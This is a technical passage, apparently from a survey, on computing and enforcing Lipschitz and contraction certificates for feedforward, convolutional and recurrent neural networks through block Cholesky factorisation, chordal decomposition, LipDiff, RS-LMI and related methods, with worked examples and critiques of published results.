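The barrier method doesn't need a semidefinite solver, but every training step still has to factorise and invert the certificate matrix $M$. This takes on the order of $n^3$ multiplications, where $n$, the number of rows in $M$, is the total number of inputs, hidden neurons and outputs. Most of that work is unnecessary in a feedforward network, because each layer feeds only the next, so most blocks of $M$ are zero.

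### Factorising the matrix block by block

Number the diagonal blocks of $M$ from 0 for the input to $l+1$ for the output, and set $\Lambda_{l+1}=I$, so that the block below diagonal block $i$ is always $-\Lambda_{i+1}W_i$. The Cholesky factor $C$, with $M=CC^\top$, then has nonzero blocks only on the diagonal, $D_0,\dots,D_{l+1}$, and directly below it, $R_0,\dots,R_l$. In 2022, Pauli and colleagues used this pattern to compute the factor one layer at a time:

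$$D_0=L\,I,\qquad R_i=-\Lambda_{i+1}W_iD_i^{-\top},\qquad D_{i+1}D_{i+1}^\top=M_{i+1,i+1}-R_iR_i^\top ,$$

where $M_{i+1,i+1}$ is $2\Lambda_{i+1}$ for a hidden layer and $I$ for the output. Each $D_{i+1}$ comes from a small Cholesky factorisation. If one of them fails, $M$ is not positive definite.

The inverse of $M$ is in general a full matrix, but the gradient needs only a few of its blocks. A weight matrix $W_i$ appears in $M$ in one block and its transpose, so its gradient involves only the matching block of $M^{-1}$. Call the diagonal blocks of the inverse $S_i$ and the ones directly below them $K_i$. A second pass, from the output back to the input, computes them:

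$$S_{l+1}=(D_{l+1}D_{l+1}^\top)^{-1},\qquad K_i=-S_{i+1}R_iD_i^{-1},\qquad S_i=(D_iD_i^\top)^{-1}-K_i^\top R_iD_i^{-1},\qquad i=l,\dots,0 .$$

The paper prints the range for $S_i$ as $l-1,\dots,0$, which leaves out $S_l$. This must be a slip, because the formula for $K_{l-1}$ contains $S_l$. With these blocks, the barrier's gradient is

$$\frac{\partial\log\det M}{\partial W_i}=-2\Lambda_{i+1}K_i ,$$

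and the derivative for a single multiplier is twice the matching diagonal entry of $S_{i+1}-K_iW_i^\top$.

For the one-neuron matrix from the previous section, with rows $(4,-2,0)$, $(-2,4,-1)$ and $(0,-1,1)$, the forward pass gives $D_0=2$, $R_0=-1$, $D_1=\sqrt3$, $R_1=-1/\sqrt3$ and $D_2=\sqrt{2/3}$. The backward pass gives $S_2=\tfrac32$, $K_1=\tfrac12$, $S_1=\tfrac12$ and $K_0=\tfrac14$. The derivatives for the two weights are therefore $-2\cdot2\cdot\tfrac14=-1$ and $-2\cdot1\cdot\tfrac12=-1$, and the derivative for the multiplier is $2(\tfrac12-\tfrac14)=0.5$. These match the earlier values, but this method doesn't calculate the corner entry of $M^{-1}$.

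### Operation counts

The larger MNIST network of 2022 has layers of 196, 100, 30 and 10 units, so $M$ has 336 rows. Ignoring constant factors, factorising $M$ as a full matrix takes $336^3$, or about 38 million, multiplications. Factorising it block by block takes about 3.4 million. The first hidden layer accounts for about 3 million of these, with $100\cdot196\cdot100\approx2$ million to form $R_0R_0^\top$ and $100^3=1$ million to factorise the result.

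The backward pass takes about 3.7 million multiplications, compared with another 38 million for a full inverse. The pass can stop before $S_0$ because that block is needed only to adjust $L$, which is fixed. An ordinary training step on a batch of 128 examples takes roughly 9 million multiplications in this network, so an extra 7 million fits reasonably well with the 74% increase in training time that Pauli and colleagues measured.

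The block factorisation saves more computation in deeper networks. For $l$ layers of $n$ neurons each, the full factorisation takes about $l^3n^3$ multiplications, while the block version takes a small multiple of $l\,n^3$. Doubling the depth therefore doubles the work for the block version, rather than multiplying it by eight, but doubling the width still multiplies it by eight because the blocks themselves are dense.

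These counts bear on an objection from 2020. Revay, Wang and Manchester (2020), in *Lipschitz-Bounded Equilibrium Networks*, wrote that barrier terms and projections become a major bottleneck even for networks of up to about 100 activations, and prohibitive for large ones. Their networks have no sequence of layers. An equilibrium network computes its hidden values $z$ by solving $z=\sigma(Wz+Ux+b)$, so every neuron can feed every other, and the certificate for a Lipschitz bound $L$ reads

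$$2\Lambda-\Lambda W-W^\top\Lambda-\frac1L W_o^\top W_o-\frac1L\Lambda UU^\top\Lambda\succ0 ,$$

where $W_o$ holds the output weights. The matrix $W$ is dense, so there are no zero blocks to exploit. In a feedforward network written in this form, $W$ would have nonzero blocks only directly below its diagonal, and the band would reappear.

Even for a dense matrix, the figure of 100 activations seems low for a barrier used with plain gradient steps, since $100^3$ is only a million multiplications. It is more plausible for projections, where a semidefinite solver has to treat the 10,000 entries of $W$ as unknowns. Revay and colleagues cite a training time from earlier work of almost 50 times that of an unconstrained network, but this was also for a method that runs a solver during training, the 2020 ADMM scheme. Their objection is much stronger for 10,000 neurons. A dense factorisation would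 take $10^{12}$ multiplications per step, although if the neurons were arranged in 100 layers of 100, a factorisation that used this structure would need a few hundred million. Revay and colleagues instead parameterised the weights so that the inequality always holds.

### Convolutional layers

A convolutional layer slides a small array of weights, the filter, over an image. At each position, it multiplies the filter's weights by the pixels beneath them and adds the products. This operation is linear, so a matrix can represent it, and that matrix can replace $W_i$ in the certificate. For an 18-by-18-pixel image and a 3-by-3 filter, the matrix is 324 by 324 but contains only nine different weights. The derivative with respect to a filter weight is the sum of the derivatives with respect to the matrix entries where that weight appears.

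Pauli and colleagues write this matrix in a form called doubly block circulant. Each row of blocks repeats the row above, shifted by one place, with the last block moving round to the front, and the entries inside each block follow the same pattern. This form assumes that a filter reaching past one edge of the image continues at the opposite edge. Many networks instead surround the image with zeros, so a bound proved for wrap-around may not hold for them. For example, if a filter subtracts from each pixel in a row of three its left neighbour, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector is $\sqrt3\approx1.73$ with wrap-around and about 1.80 with zero padding. A bound of 1.75 would therefore be correct with wrap-around but false with zero padding. Building the matrix for the padding the network uses avoids this error.

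For larger images, the unrolled matrix becomes impractical. A layer that outputs 64 channels of 32 by 32 pixels has 65,536 neurons. The convolution matrix is mostly zeros, but its contribution to the Cholesky factor and the inverse generally isn't. One dense block for this layer has 4.3 billion entries, which take up 17 gigabytes as 32-bit numbers.

Control theory offers a description whose size does not depend on the image. It treats the filter as a small machine that moves along the row and remembers the pixels it still needs. For the filter above, the memory $s$ is the previous pixel, the input $u$ is the current one, and the output is $u-s$. Suppose some number $p\ge0$ satisfies

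$$L^2u^2-(u-s)^2\ \ge\ p\,u^2-p\,s^2\qquad\text{for all }u\text{ and }s .$$

After each step, $u$ becomes the new $s$, so when one adds up these inequalities along the row, the terms on the right cancel except for the first and the last. The first is zero because the memory starts empty, and the last cannot be negative. The sum of the squared outputs is therefore at most $L^2$ times the sum of the squared inputs. The condition itself is a matrix inequality with only two rows,

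$$\begin{bmatrix}L^2-1-p&1\\1&p-1\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 ,$$

and the smallest possible value is $L=2$, at $p=2$. This bound covers rows of every length. It is somewhat loose for three pixels and almost exact for a hundred, where the true factor is 1.9998.

Describing a convolution over an image takes two memories, one that moves along the rows and one that moves down the columns. *Scalable Lipschitz Estimation for CNNs* (2024) lists semidefinite programs of this kind for one- and two-dimensional convolutional networks. The size of each program's matrix inequality depends on the number of channels and the filter size. Because the same small inequality must hold at every position, all neurons in a channel share a multiplier, which can loosen the bound. LipKernel, covered in a later section, uses the two-memory description to construct convolutional layers that satisfy the inequality automatically.

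### The generative-network experiment

Pauli and colleagues tested the block method on the Wasserstein GAN from the opening section, which consists of an image generator and a discriminator that tells its images from real ones. The Wasserstein distance measures how far the generated images are from the real ones as a population. It is the least average distance by which one would have to move the images of one population to turn it into the other. A theorem called Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality expresses it as

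$$\max_{f}\ \mathbb E\big[f(\text{real image})\big]-\mathbb E\big[f(\text{generated image})\big],$$

where $f$ ranges over all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The discriminator plays the part of $f$. Without the limit, multiplying $f$ by ten would multiply the difference by ten, and there would be no maximum to find.

The original method for enforcing the limit is weight clipping, which restricts every weight to a fixed interval after each training step. This controls the Lipschitz constant only indirectly, and it excludes many functions that a limit on the whole network would allow. The gradient penalty, described in the opening section, replaced clipping but gives no proof that the network meets the limit. Pauli and colleagues compared both with the barrier method on MNIST digits reduced to 18 by 18 pixels. They trained five networks per method, all with the same architecture,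 which included a partly convolutional discriminator with three hidden layers.

| Method | Mean bound | Largest bound | Relative training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight clipping | 0.0053 | 0.0061 | 1 |
| Gradient penalty | 1,234 | 2,161 | 1.15 |
| Barrier, fixed multipliers | 1.395 | 1.519 | 2.41 |
| Barrier, free multipliers | 1.381 | 1.495 | 2.42 |

Clipping left the discriminator with a Lipschitz constant at least 160 times smaller than the theory allows. The barrier method took about 2.1 times as long as the gradient penalty, which is modest for a constraint on a matrix this large. After 100 epochs, its generator produced recognisable digits, while the images from the other two methods hardly resembled digits. These samples are weak evidence about image quality, because Pauli and colleagues reported no numerical score and ran every method with default or recommended settings, even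 though they note that the older methods need careful tuning.

The bounds of about 1.4 for networks constrained to a bound of 1 come from the cruder calculation mentioned in the opening section. Pauli and colleagues gave all neurons the same multiplier, split the network in two and multiplied the bounds of the halves, as Fazlyab and colleagues had done for very deep networks.

They could have confirmed the bound of 1 by running the Cholesky test with $L=1$ on the final weights and the multipliers from training, without solving another semidefinite program.

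### Splitting the inequality for a solver

A solver can also exploit the zero blocks by using chordal decomposition. The matrix's sparsity pattern can be drawn as a graph with one point for each row and a line between two points if the entry in that row and column may be nonzero. The graph is chordal if every loop of four or more points has a line between two points that are not neighbours on the loop. If the graph is chordal, the matrix is positive semidefinite exactly when it is a sum of small positive semidefinite pieces, one for each maximal group of points that are all joined to one another.

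In LipSDP these groups are pairs of neighbouring layers. For the one-neuron matrix, the decomposition is

$$\begin{bmatrix}4&-2&0\\-2&4&-1\\0&-1&1\end{bmatrix}=\begin{bmatrix}4&-2&0\\-2&a&0\\0&0&0\end{bmatrix}+\begin{bmatrix}0&0&0\\0&4-a&-1\\0&-1&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

The first piece is positive semidefinite if $a\ge1$ and the second if $a\le3$, so any $a$ between 1 and 3 proves the claim. The block Cholesky recursion amounts to taking $a=1$, the smallest value that makes the first piece positive semidefinite, and checking whether the second piece is too. A solver treats $a$ as one more unknown, and in a real network $a$ is a matrix the size of a layer.

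In *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (2022), Xue, Lindemann and colleagues proved that the split program gives the same bound as LipSDP. In tests on 50 networks with random weights, 5 to 50 layers deep and 10 to 50 neurons wide, the split version was much faster for networks deeper than about 20 layers. They also tried adding multipliers that couple nearby neurons, but those versions rely on the faulty claim in the original LipSDP paper. They acknowledged in a later footnote that in general only the version without coupling gives a certified bound.

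Adding layers increases the number of pieces but not their size, though wide layers still make each piece large. The decomposition has little benefit for barrier training, because the block recursion already uses the same zeros without extra unknowns.

ECLipsE, the layer-by-layer approximation of LipSDP mentioned earlier, goes further and chooses the multipliers during a single forward pass. Scale the certificate so that the input block is $I$ and the output block $L^2I$. Then start from $X_0=I$ and compute, for each hidden layer,

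$$X_i=2\Lambda_i-\Lambda_iW_{i-1}X_{i-1}^{-1}W_{i-1}^\top\Lambda_i ,\qquad\text{and finally}\qquad L^2=\big\|W_lX_l^{-1}W_l^\top\big\| .$$

This is the Cholesky recursion again, with $X_i=D_iD_i^\top$. ECLipsE finds each $\Lambda_i$ with a small semidefinite program that also depends on the next weight matrix. According to *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, ECLipsE's memory use does not grow with depth and its running time grows linearly.

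ECLipsE-Fast replaces the small programs with the formula $\Lambda_i=I/s_i$, where $s_i=\|W_{i-1}X_{i-1}^{-1}W_{i-1}^\top\|$. This makes the smallest eigenvalue of $X_i$ as large as a single shared multiplier can. That eigenvalue is then at least $1/s_i$, so $s_{i+1}\le\|W_i\|^2s_i$, and the final bound is never worse than the product of the norms. For the two-neuron network from the section on Lipschitz bounds, ECLipsE-Fast gives $\sqrt2$, the geometric mean of LipSDP's 1 and the product's 2. Later variants use other closed formulas and often give tighter bounds, but *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes the trade-off between scale and tightness as unresolved. All these methods take the weights as given, so they don't by themselves change the network.

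### LipDiff and the eigenvalue penalty

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs*, replaced the matrix inequality in LipSDP with a penalty on its violation. Their program, LipDiff, also works on a trained network. In its simplest case, a network with one hidden layer, one output and output weights $v$, it minimises

$$\zeta+\rho\,\lambda_{\max}^+(C)$$

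by gradient descent. In this formula, $C$ is a matrix built from the weights, the multipliers and the number $\zeta$, and the original constraint requires that $C$ have no positive eigenvalue. As before, $\lambda_{\max}^+$ is the largest eigenvalue, or zero if that is negative.

Penalties usually give only approximate solutions, but this one is exact if $\rho$ is large enough. To find a sufficient value, Wang and colleagues used a fact that LipSDP leaves implicit: if the input changes by a vector of length at most 1, the output of neuron $i$ changes by at most the length of its weight vector $w_i$. The vector $\eta$ that stacks the number 1, the input change and the changes in the neurons' outputs therefore has a squared length of at most

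$$\rho=2+\sum_i\|w_i\|^2 .$$

They constructed $C$ so that $2v\Delta w\le\zeta+\eta^\top C\eta$ for every such change, where $\Delta w$ is again the changes in the neurons' outputs. The last term is at most $\|\eta\|^2\lambda_{\max}^+(C)$, and so at most $\rho\,\lambda_{\max}^+(C)$. Half the objective is therefore a valid Lipschitz bound at every step, even if $C$ still has positive eigenvalues, so the user can stop at any time.

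LipDiff estimates the eigenvalue quickly with the Lanczos method, which only needs to multiply $C$ by vectors and so benefits from the many zeros in $C$. This estimate never exceeds the true eigenvalue, so a bound based on it could be too low. The implementation therefore needs the exact eigenvalue for a proof, and Wang and colleagues kept the full matrix in memory to compute it.

On a small MNIST network with 128 hidden neurons, LipDiff gave a bound of 4.90 and LipSDP gave 4.82, while the product of the norms was 9.31. For a convolutional MNIST network, $C$ had 4,021 rows, and a standard solver ran out of memory on a server with 528 gigabytes. LipDiff reduced the bound from 24.79 to 14.76 in three minutes. For a CIFAR-10 network, which takes small colour photographs as inputs, $C$ had 22,529 rows. LipDiff reduced the bound from 35.45 to 14.82 in 46 minutes, using 60 gigabytes of memory.

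The choice of initial multipliers strongly affects the bound. Wang and colleagues started from multipliers that they derived to reproduce the product of the norms exactly, so the result could only improve on that product. When they started from random multipliers, the CIFAR-10 bound was still 1,732 after the same number of steps. They had to split AlexNet into parts and multiply the parts' bounds, but the result was still 73% below the product of the norms.

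### RS-LMI

*A Scalable Approach for Safe and Robust Learning via Lipschitz-Constrained Networks* proposes randomised subspace linear matrix inequalities (RS-LMI) for training large networks. RS-LMI is the large-scale counterpart of Lip-Loop, from the same paper, and makes two simplifications.

The first replaces the joint certificate with one inequality per layer,

$$\tau_kI-W_k^\top W_k\succeq0 ,$$

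and takes $\prod_k\sqrt{\tau_k}$ as the Lipschitz bound. The smallest permitted $\sqrt{\tau_k}$ is the spectral norm of $W_k$, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector, so the result is the product of the norms that Szegedy and colleagues had used in 2013. The bound is valid, but the paper's theorem goes further and equates it with the LipSDP bound. The two-neuron network is a counterexample, since LipSDP gives 1 and the product gives 2. Splitting the certificate by layers discards the information that slopes cannot be negative, along with every other advantage of the semidefinite approach.

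The second simplification tests each inequality only in some directions. Before training, RS-LMI draws a random matrix $G_k$ with $m$ columns, far fewer than the layer has inputs, and requires only

$$G_k^\top\big(\tau_kI-W_k^\top W_k\big)G_k\succeq0 .$$

The full inequality implies the projected one, but the converse is false. Suppose a layer has two inputs and the weights $(0.5,\,100)$, and $G_k$ has the single column $(1,0)^\top$. With $\tau_k=1$ the projected inequality becomes $1-0.25\ge0$, which holds even though the layer can stretch its input by a factor of 100. Random columns would rarely miss the large weight entirely, but with $m$ columns and $n$ inputs there is always an $(n-m)$-dimensional space of directions that the test does not check.

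The paper justifies the projection with the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, by which a suitably scaled random projection roughly preserves the lengths of a limited number of vectors with high probability. A spectral norm, however, concerns all directions. The lemma also assumes that the vectors do not depend on the projection, but RS-LMI trains the weights while $G_k$ stays fixed, so the weights can grow in directions that the test does not cover. Training also replaces the inequality with a penalty, which contains $\tau_kI$ where the projected inequality has $\tau_kG_k^\top G_k$. These terms are equal only if the columns of $G_k$ are orthonormal, which random Gaussian columns generally are not.

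The resulting $\prod_k\sqrt{\tau_k}$ is therefore an estimate and not a certificate. Computing an upper bound on the spectral norm of every layer after training and multiplying the bounds would give a certificate with little extra work.

| Network | Measure | GloRo | LipDiff | LipDiff, exact eigenvalue | RS-LMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Accuracy | 77% | 80% | 78% | 83.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Lipschitz bound | 35.45 | 14.82 | 18.52 | 13.58 |
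| CIFAR-10 | Time | 5,520 s | 2,777 s | 36,000 s | 1,102 s |
| CIFAR-10 | Memory | 0.51 GB | 60.05 GB | 51.39 GB | 0.24 GB |
| ImageNet | Accuracy | 35.5% | 66% | infeasible | 63% |
| ImageNet | Lipschitz bound | 195,633 | 52,546 | infeasible | 65,464 |
| ImageNet | Time | 2,157 s | 29,648 s | infeasible | 1,533 s |
| ImageNet | Memory | 5.28 GB | 116.8 GB | infeasible | 5.41 GB |

The paper says RS-LMI gives the tightest bound, but this is true only for CIFAR-10. LipDiff's bound is lower on ImageNet, and both versions of LipDiff have lower bounds on MNIST (14.76 and 13.08, against 15.09 for RS-LMI). RS-LMI saves much memory only compared with LipDiff. On ImageNet, it uses about as much memory as GloRo, a training method based on the product of the norms. This is expected, since both methods treat the layers separately.

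The comparison with LipDiff also mixes analysing a trained network with training a new one. The LipDiff bounds, times and memory figures for CIFAR-10 match those that Wang and colleagues reported for a trained network, and the 36,000 seconds is their ten-hour time limit. RS-LMI trains a new network to have small norms, so its bound of 13.58 applies to a different network and doesn't show that its estimate is tighter. Both versions of LipDiff analysed the same CIFAR-10 network, so the different accuracies in the table, 80% and 78%, are hard to explain.

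The ImageNet figures would offer little protection even if they were certified. With a bound of 65,464, a lead of 1 for the winning class rules out only attacks smaller than about 0.00001. The network is a ResNet-18, and the paper's layerwise theorem doesn't cover its shortcuts, which add a block's input to its output. A block with a shortcut can stretch its input by up to 1 plus the product of its norms, so the product alone could be too small to be a valid bound.

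On the small MNIST network used to test Lip-Loop, RS-LMI reached 97.8% accuracy with a reported bound of 10.3, compared with 97.1% and 9.8 for Lip-Loop. The paper presents this as evidence that the random projection preserves the tightness of the certificate. But the two methods trained different networks, and RS-LMI's bound is unverified. If the spectral norms confirmed that bound, the result would weaken the case for semidefinite constraints on such networks, because a network trained only to keep the product of its norms small would have done almost as well.

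## Stability constraints on recurrent networks

A recurrent network applies the same weights at every time step, so small errors can build up. A difference that grows by 1% per step is about 21,000 times as large after a thousand steps. A Lipschitz bound of 1.01 would be excellent for a feedforward network, but the map from one state to the next needs a bound below 1. A certificate can use any suitable measure of the distance between two states, and much of the work is in finding one.

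### Comparing two runs

Ravasio, Sbardi and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-informed structured learning of a class of recurrent neural networks with guaranteed properties*, define contraction by an inequality. If two runs $a$ and $b$ of the same network receive the same inputs, then

$$\|x^a_t-x^b_t\|\le C\,r^t\,\|x^a_0-x^b_0\|$$

for some constant $C$ and some rate $r<1$. The constant lets the gap grow at first, as long as it shrinks exponentially in the long run.

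Incremental input-to-state stability, or δISS, also covers runs with different inputs. The gap between the states must stay below the sum of two terms. One depends on the initial gap and fades with time, and the other depends on the largest difference between the inputs. The incremental gain $\gamma$ compares accumulated differences instead of the largest ones. Over any stretch of time,

$$\sum_t\|\Delta y_t\|^2\le\gamma^2\sum_t\|\Delta u_t\|^2+d ,$$

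where $d$ depends only on the two starting states and is zero if they are equal.

For the linear system $x_{t+1}=0.9x_t+u_t$ with output $y_t=x_t$, the gap between two runs with equal inputs shrinks by 10% per step. If the inputs differ by a constant 1, the gap between the states approaches 10, and the incremental gain is also 10. If the coefficient is 0.99 instead of 0.9, the system still contracts, but its incremental gain is 100.

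### The contraction inequality

Take the simplest recurrent network, $x_{t+1}=\Phi(Wx_t+Bu_t+b)$, where $\Phi$ applies an activation function with slopes between 0 and 1 to every entry. Let $\Delta x_t$ be the gap between two runs with the same inputs, and measure it by $V_t=\Delta x_t^\top P\,\Delta x_t$ with an unknown positive definite matrix $P$. The derivation follows the one for Lipschitz bounds:

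1. The distance must shrink at every step, so $r^2\Delta x_t^\top P\Delta x_t-\Delta x_{t+1}^\top P\Delta x_{t+1}$ must be at least zero.
2. The neurons' inputs differ by $W\Delta x_t$ and their outputs by $\Delta x_{t+1}$. Their quadratic constraints, weighted by the multipliers, give $2\Delta x_{t+1}^\top\Lambda(W\Delta x_t-\Delta x_{t+1})\ge0$.
3. If the first expression is always at least as large as the second, it is never negative. This is the case when
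$$\begin{bmatrix}r^2P&-W^\top\Lambda\\-\Lambda W&2\Lambda-P\end{bmatrix}\succeq0 .$$

For a single neuron, some $P$ and $\Lambda$ satisfy the inequality exactly when $|w|\le r$.

Gokhale, Proskurnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Contracting Neural Networks*, derive this condition along with seven relatives, for two network types, for discrete and continuous time, and for slopes between 0 and 1 or between $-1$ and 1. They prove that ruling out negative slopes enlarges the set of permitted weight matrices. A small example shows why. Let

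$$W=\begin{bmatrix}0.8&0.8\\-0.8&-0.8\end{bmatrix}.$$

Both neurons respond only to the sum of the two states. If their chord slopes are $s_1$ and $s_2$, one step multiplies the gap in that sum by $0.8(s_1-s_2)$. With slopes between 0 and 1, the factor is at most 0.8 in size and the network contracts. With slopes down to $-1$, it could reach 1.6 and the gap could grow, so no valid certificate for that wider class can accept $W$. The inequality above accepts it with $\Lambda=I$ and

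$$P=\begin{bmatrix}0.9&0.7\\0.7&0.9\end{bmatrix}$$

for any rate $r$ of about 0.943 or more, and other choices of $P$ bring the rate arbitrarily close to 0.8.

Gokhale and colleagues also prove that every weight matrix permitted in discrete time is permitted in continuous time, where the network obeys $\dot x=-x+\Phi(Wx+Bu)$. The converse is false. For example, a single neuron with $w=-5$ contracts in continuous time because negative feedback pulls the state back smoothly, but in discrete time the same weight can make the state overshoot further at each step.

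### The implicit form

In this simplest network, treating the product $\Lambda W$ as an unknown is enough to make the inequality linear. In the robust recurrent network that Revay and colleagues proposed in 2020, part of the state passes from step to step without going through an activation function, and this linear part multiplies $P$.

Stable linear systems do not form a convex set either. The matrices

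$$A_1=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&2\\0&0.5\end{bmatrix},\qquad A_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.5&0\\2&0.5\end{bmatrix}$$

both have only the eigenvalue 0.5, so $x_{t+1}=A_1x_t$ and $x_{t+1}=A_2x_t$ are both stable. Their average has an eigenvalue of 1.5 and is unstable.

Revay and colleagues avoid this problem by writing the model with two redundant matrices, an invertible $E$ and the multipliers $\Lambda$:

$$Ex_{t+1}=Fx_t+B_1w_t+B_2u_t,\qquad \Lambda v_t=Cx_t+Du_t+b,\qquad w_t=\Phi(v_t).$$

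Multiplying by $E^{-1}$ and $\Lambda^{-1}$ recovers an ordinary network, so the two matrices add nothing to what the model can compute. They do allow a more convenient distance, $V_t=\Delta x_t^\top E^\top P^{-1}E\,\Delta x_t$. The next distance is then $V_{t+1}=(F\Delta x_t+B_1\Delta w_t)^\top P^{-1}(F\Delta x_t+B_1\Delta w_t)$, and the same three steps lead to the requirement

$$\begin{bmatrix}E^\top P^{-1}E&-C^\top\\-C&2\Lambda\end{bmatrix}\succ G^\top P^{-1}G,\qquad G=\begin{bmatrix}F&B_1\end{bmatrix}.$$

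A Schur complement deals with the right-hand side. Only $E^\top P^{-1}E$ still spoils convexity. Since $(E-P)^\top P^{-1}(E-P)$ is positive semidefinite, $E^\top P^{-1}E$ is never smaller than $E+E^\top-P$, and putting the smaller expression in its place gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}E+E^\top-P&-C^\top&F^\top\\-C&2\Lambda&B_1^\top\\F&B_1&P\end{bmatrix}\succ0 .$$

This is linear in every unknown. The replacement excludes no network that the earlier requirement would certify, because any such network can also be written with $E=P$, which makes the two expressions equal.

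For example, the linear system $A_1$ has an implicit form with $E=P=\mathrm{diag}(1,8)$ and $F=EA_1$, and $A_2$ has one with $E=P=\mathrm{diag}(8,1)$ and $F=EA_2$. Averaging these implicit forms, instead of $A_1$ and $A_2$ themselves, gives a system whose matrix has 0.5 on the diagonal and 0.22 off it. The largest eigenvalue is 0.72, so the system is stable.

To limit the incremental gain as well, Revay and colleagues require

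$$V_{t+1}-V_t\le\gamma\|\Delta u_t\|^2-\frac1\gamma\|\Delta y_t\|^2 .$$

Summing this over time gives the gain bound $\gamma$, with $d=\gamma V_0$. The resulting matrix inequality is larger but still convex. Every network that satisfies the contraction inequality provably has some finite gain, and the model class provably contains all stable linear systems.

The training loss remains nonconvex, since the network's output after many steps is a complicated function of its weights. Convexity only makes the constraint easier to handle. A solver can find the nearest permitted weights, and a barrier or penalty term has no suboptimal local minima of its own.

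### Contracting implicit networks

A year earlier, Revay and Manchester (2019), in *Contracting Implicit Recurrent Neural Networks*, had used the implicit form for networks that pass through several layers within each time step. Earlier stable networks required every weight matrix to have a spectral norm below 1, which amounts to fixing $P=I$. This excludes harmless networks. The ReLU network with the weight matrix

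$$\begin{bmatrix}0.8&1\\0&0.8\end{bmatrix}$$

can stretch a vector by a factor of 1.44 in one step, but it contracts when $P=\mathrm{diag}(1,10)$ measures the distance.

The 2019 model has one inequality per layer,

$$\begin{bmatrix}P_{\ell+1}&W_\ell\\W_\ell^\top&E_\ell+E_\ell^\top-P_\ell\end{bmatrix}\succeq0,\qquad\ell=0,\dots,L-1 ,$$

with diagonal matrices $P_\ell$. It uses slopes between $-1$ and 1 and so gives up the advantage of excluding negative ones. To make the distance shrink by a factor $\lambda$ over a full pass, the paper sets $P_0=\lambda P_L$. This is the wrong way round for $\lambda<1$. For a single neuron it would permit weights up to $1/\sqrt\lambda$, which is more than 1, while $P_L=\lambda P_0$ gives the intended limit of $\sqrt\lambda$. For $\lambda=1$ the two versions agree, but then the inequality guarantees only that gaps do not grow.

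Revay and Manchester enforced the inequalities with the Burer–Monteiro method. A matrix of the form $\mathcal L\mathcal L^\top$ is always positive semidefinite, so they introduced an auxiliary matrix $\mathcal L$ for each constraint and penalised the squared difference between $M$ and $\mathcal L\mathcal L^\top$. They trained the network weights and $\mathcal L$ together with Adam, starting the penalty weight at 500 and multiplying it by ten whenever a violation exceeded 0.001. This method needs neither a solver during training nor a feasible starting point. However, the equality holds only approximately after training, so $M$ may have slightly negative eigenvalues, and a proof would require a final test like the one used with the barrier method.

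To initialise the network, they drew random weights whose eigenvalues spread over a disc of a chosen radius, so that the network began with both fast and slow modes. They then solved one convex program to find a nearby contracting model.

On data from a simulated nonlinear system, networks with the contraction constraint trained as well as the same implicit networks without it, but limiting the spectral norm of ordinary networks severely hindered training. A second test used motion capture of nine people walking across a flat floor and climbing stairs. The networks had to predict the joint angles of the left leg from the movements of the other limbs, as a controller for a prosthetic leg might. Some unconstrained networks became unstable and produced unbounded errors. Almost all contracting networks, including all those with three layers, were more accurate than the matching networks with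 limited norms. They also trained faster, but this may be partly because they were initialised differently from the ordinary networks.

### Robust recurrent networks

In 2020, Revay and colleagues tested the richer model on a simulated chain of four masses joined by springs and dampers. The networks had to predict the position of the last mass from the force on the first. The springs became four times as stiff when stretched or compressed by more than a certain amount, so the system behaved differently under large forces. The researchers trained the networks on 100 sequences of 1,000 steps, with random forces that had a standard deviation of 3 newtons, and tested them on smaller and larger forces too.

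The baselines were an ordinary recurrent network, an LSTM, the contracting implicit network of 2019 and a network with limited spectral norm. All had a state of dimension 10. Near the training amplitude, the LSTM and the robust network had similar errors. At amplitudes further from it, errors rose quickly for the LSTM and the ordinary network but slowly for all the stable models. The robust network with only the contraction constraint had the lowest error at every amplitude. When the force had a standard deviation of 10 newtons, this network still followed the true motion in a typical run, while the LSTM and the ordinary network deviated from it for long periods.

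For each network, they also used gradient ascent to search for two input sequences whose outputs differed as much as possible relative to the difference between the inputs. The resulting ratio is a lower bound on the true gain, and it was much smaller for the robust network than for the LSTM. Tightening the certified gain reduced the sensitivity further but increased the error. The certified upper bounds were close to these lower bounds, especially for networks limited to a gain of 3, so they overestimated the true gain only slightly there. The paper shows these errors and gains only in plots. Each epoch took nearly four times as long with the barrier method as for the ordinary network.

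These results suggest that a stability constraint can improve generalisation, but the test system was well suited to the constraint. Its dampers remove energy from the chain, so the effect of the initial state fades over time, as it does in the constrained model.

### Other certificates for networks with memory

The inequality that limits the gain is a case of dissipativity, from control theory. A system is dissipative if a stored quantity, here $V_t$, never rises by more than a supply that depends on the inputs and outputs. Different supplies express different properties. In *Robustness analysis and training of recurrent neural networks using dissipativity theory*, Pauli, Berberich and Allgöwer (2022) apply dissipativity to the gain and to H₂ performance, which for a linear system measures the average output caused by random input noise. They derive linear matrix inequalities for training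 with either property and report that the constraints made a recurrent network more robust in a numerical example.

Another option is to combine a stability certificate with prior knowledge of the system. Frank, Holicki and colleagues (2026), in *Regularised neural network based nonlinear system identification with prior system knowledge*, start from a linear model and train a recurrent network only on what this model does not explain, while ensuring that the combined model is stable from input to output.

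A gain bound is less informative when a program often restarts the model from an estimated state, as in model predictive control, which simulates the near future afresh at every step. The 2020 method bounds the effect of errors in the starting state with the term $d=\gamma V_0$. Hamelbeck and Schiffer (2025), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification for Recurrent Neural Networks via Convex Relaxation*, therefore go too far in objecting that the method does not account for these errors. But the training objective isn't designed to make that term small, and the bound may be loose.

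RNN-SDP analyses a trained network over a fixed number of steps. It writes out the steps as the layers of a feedforward network, treats the starting state as part of the input, and solves a semidefinite program like LipSDP. For a simulated system of connected tanks, its bounds on sensitivity were about 1% above the largest value found by search when sequences were short, and about 30% above it when they were long. The program grows with the number of steps, and the network still needs a separate stability constraint to keep the bound finite as the sequence gets longer.

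### Making the whole training problem convex

Ravasio and colleagues restrict the model until the loss becomes convex too. Their network is of the recurrent equilibrium type, in which the neurons can feed one another within a time step. (A later section covers these networks and the faster *R2DN* (2025).) They choose all the internal matrices before training, partly at random, and train only the matrices $C$, $D$ and $D_s$ in the output equation

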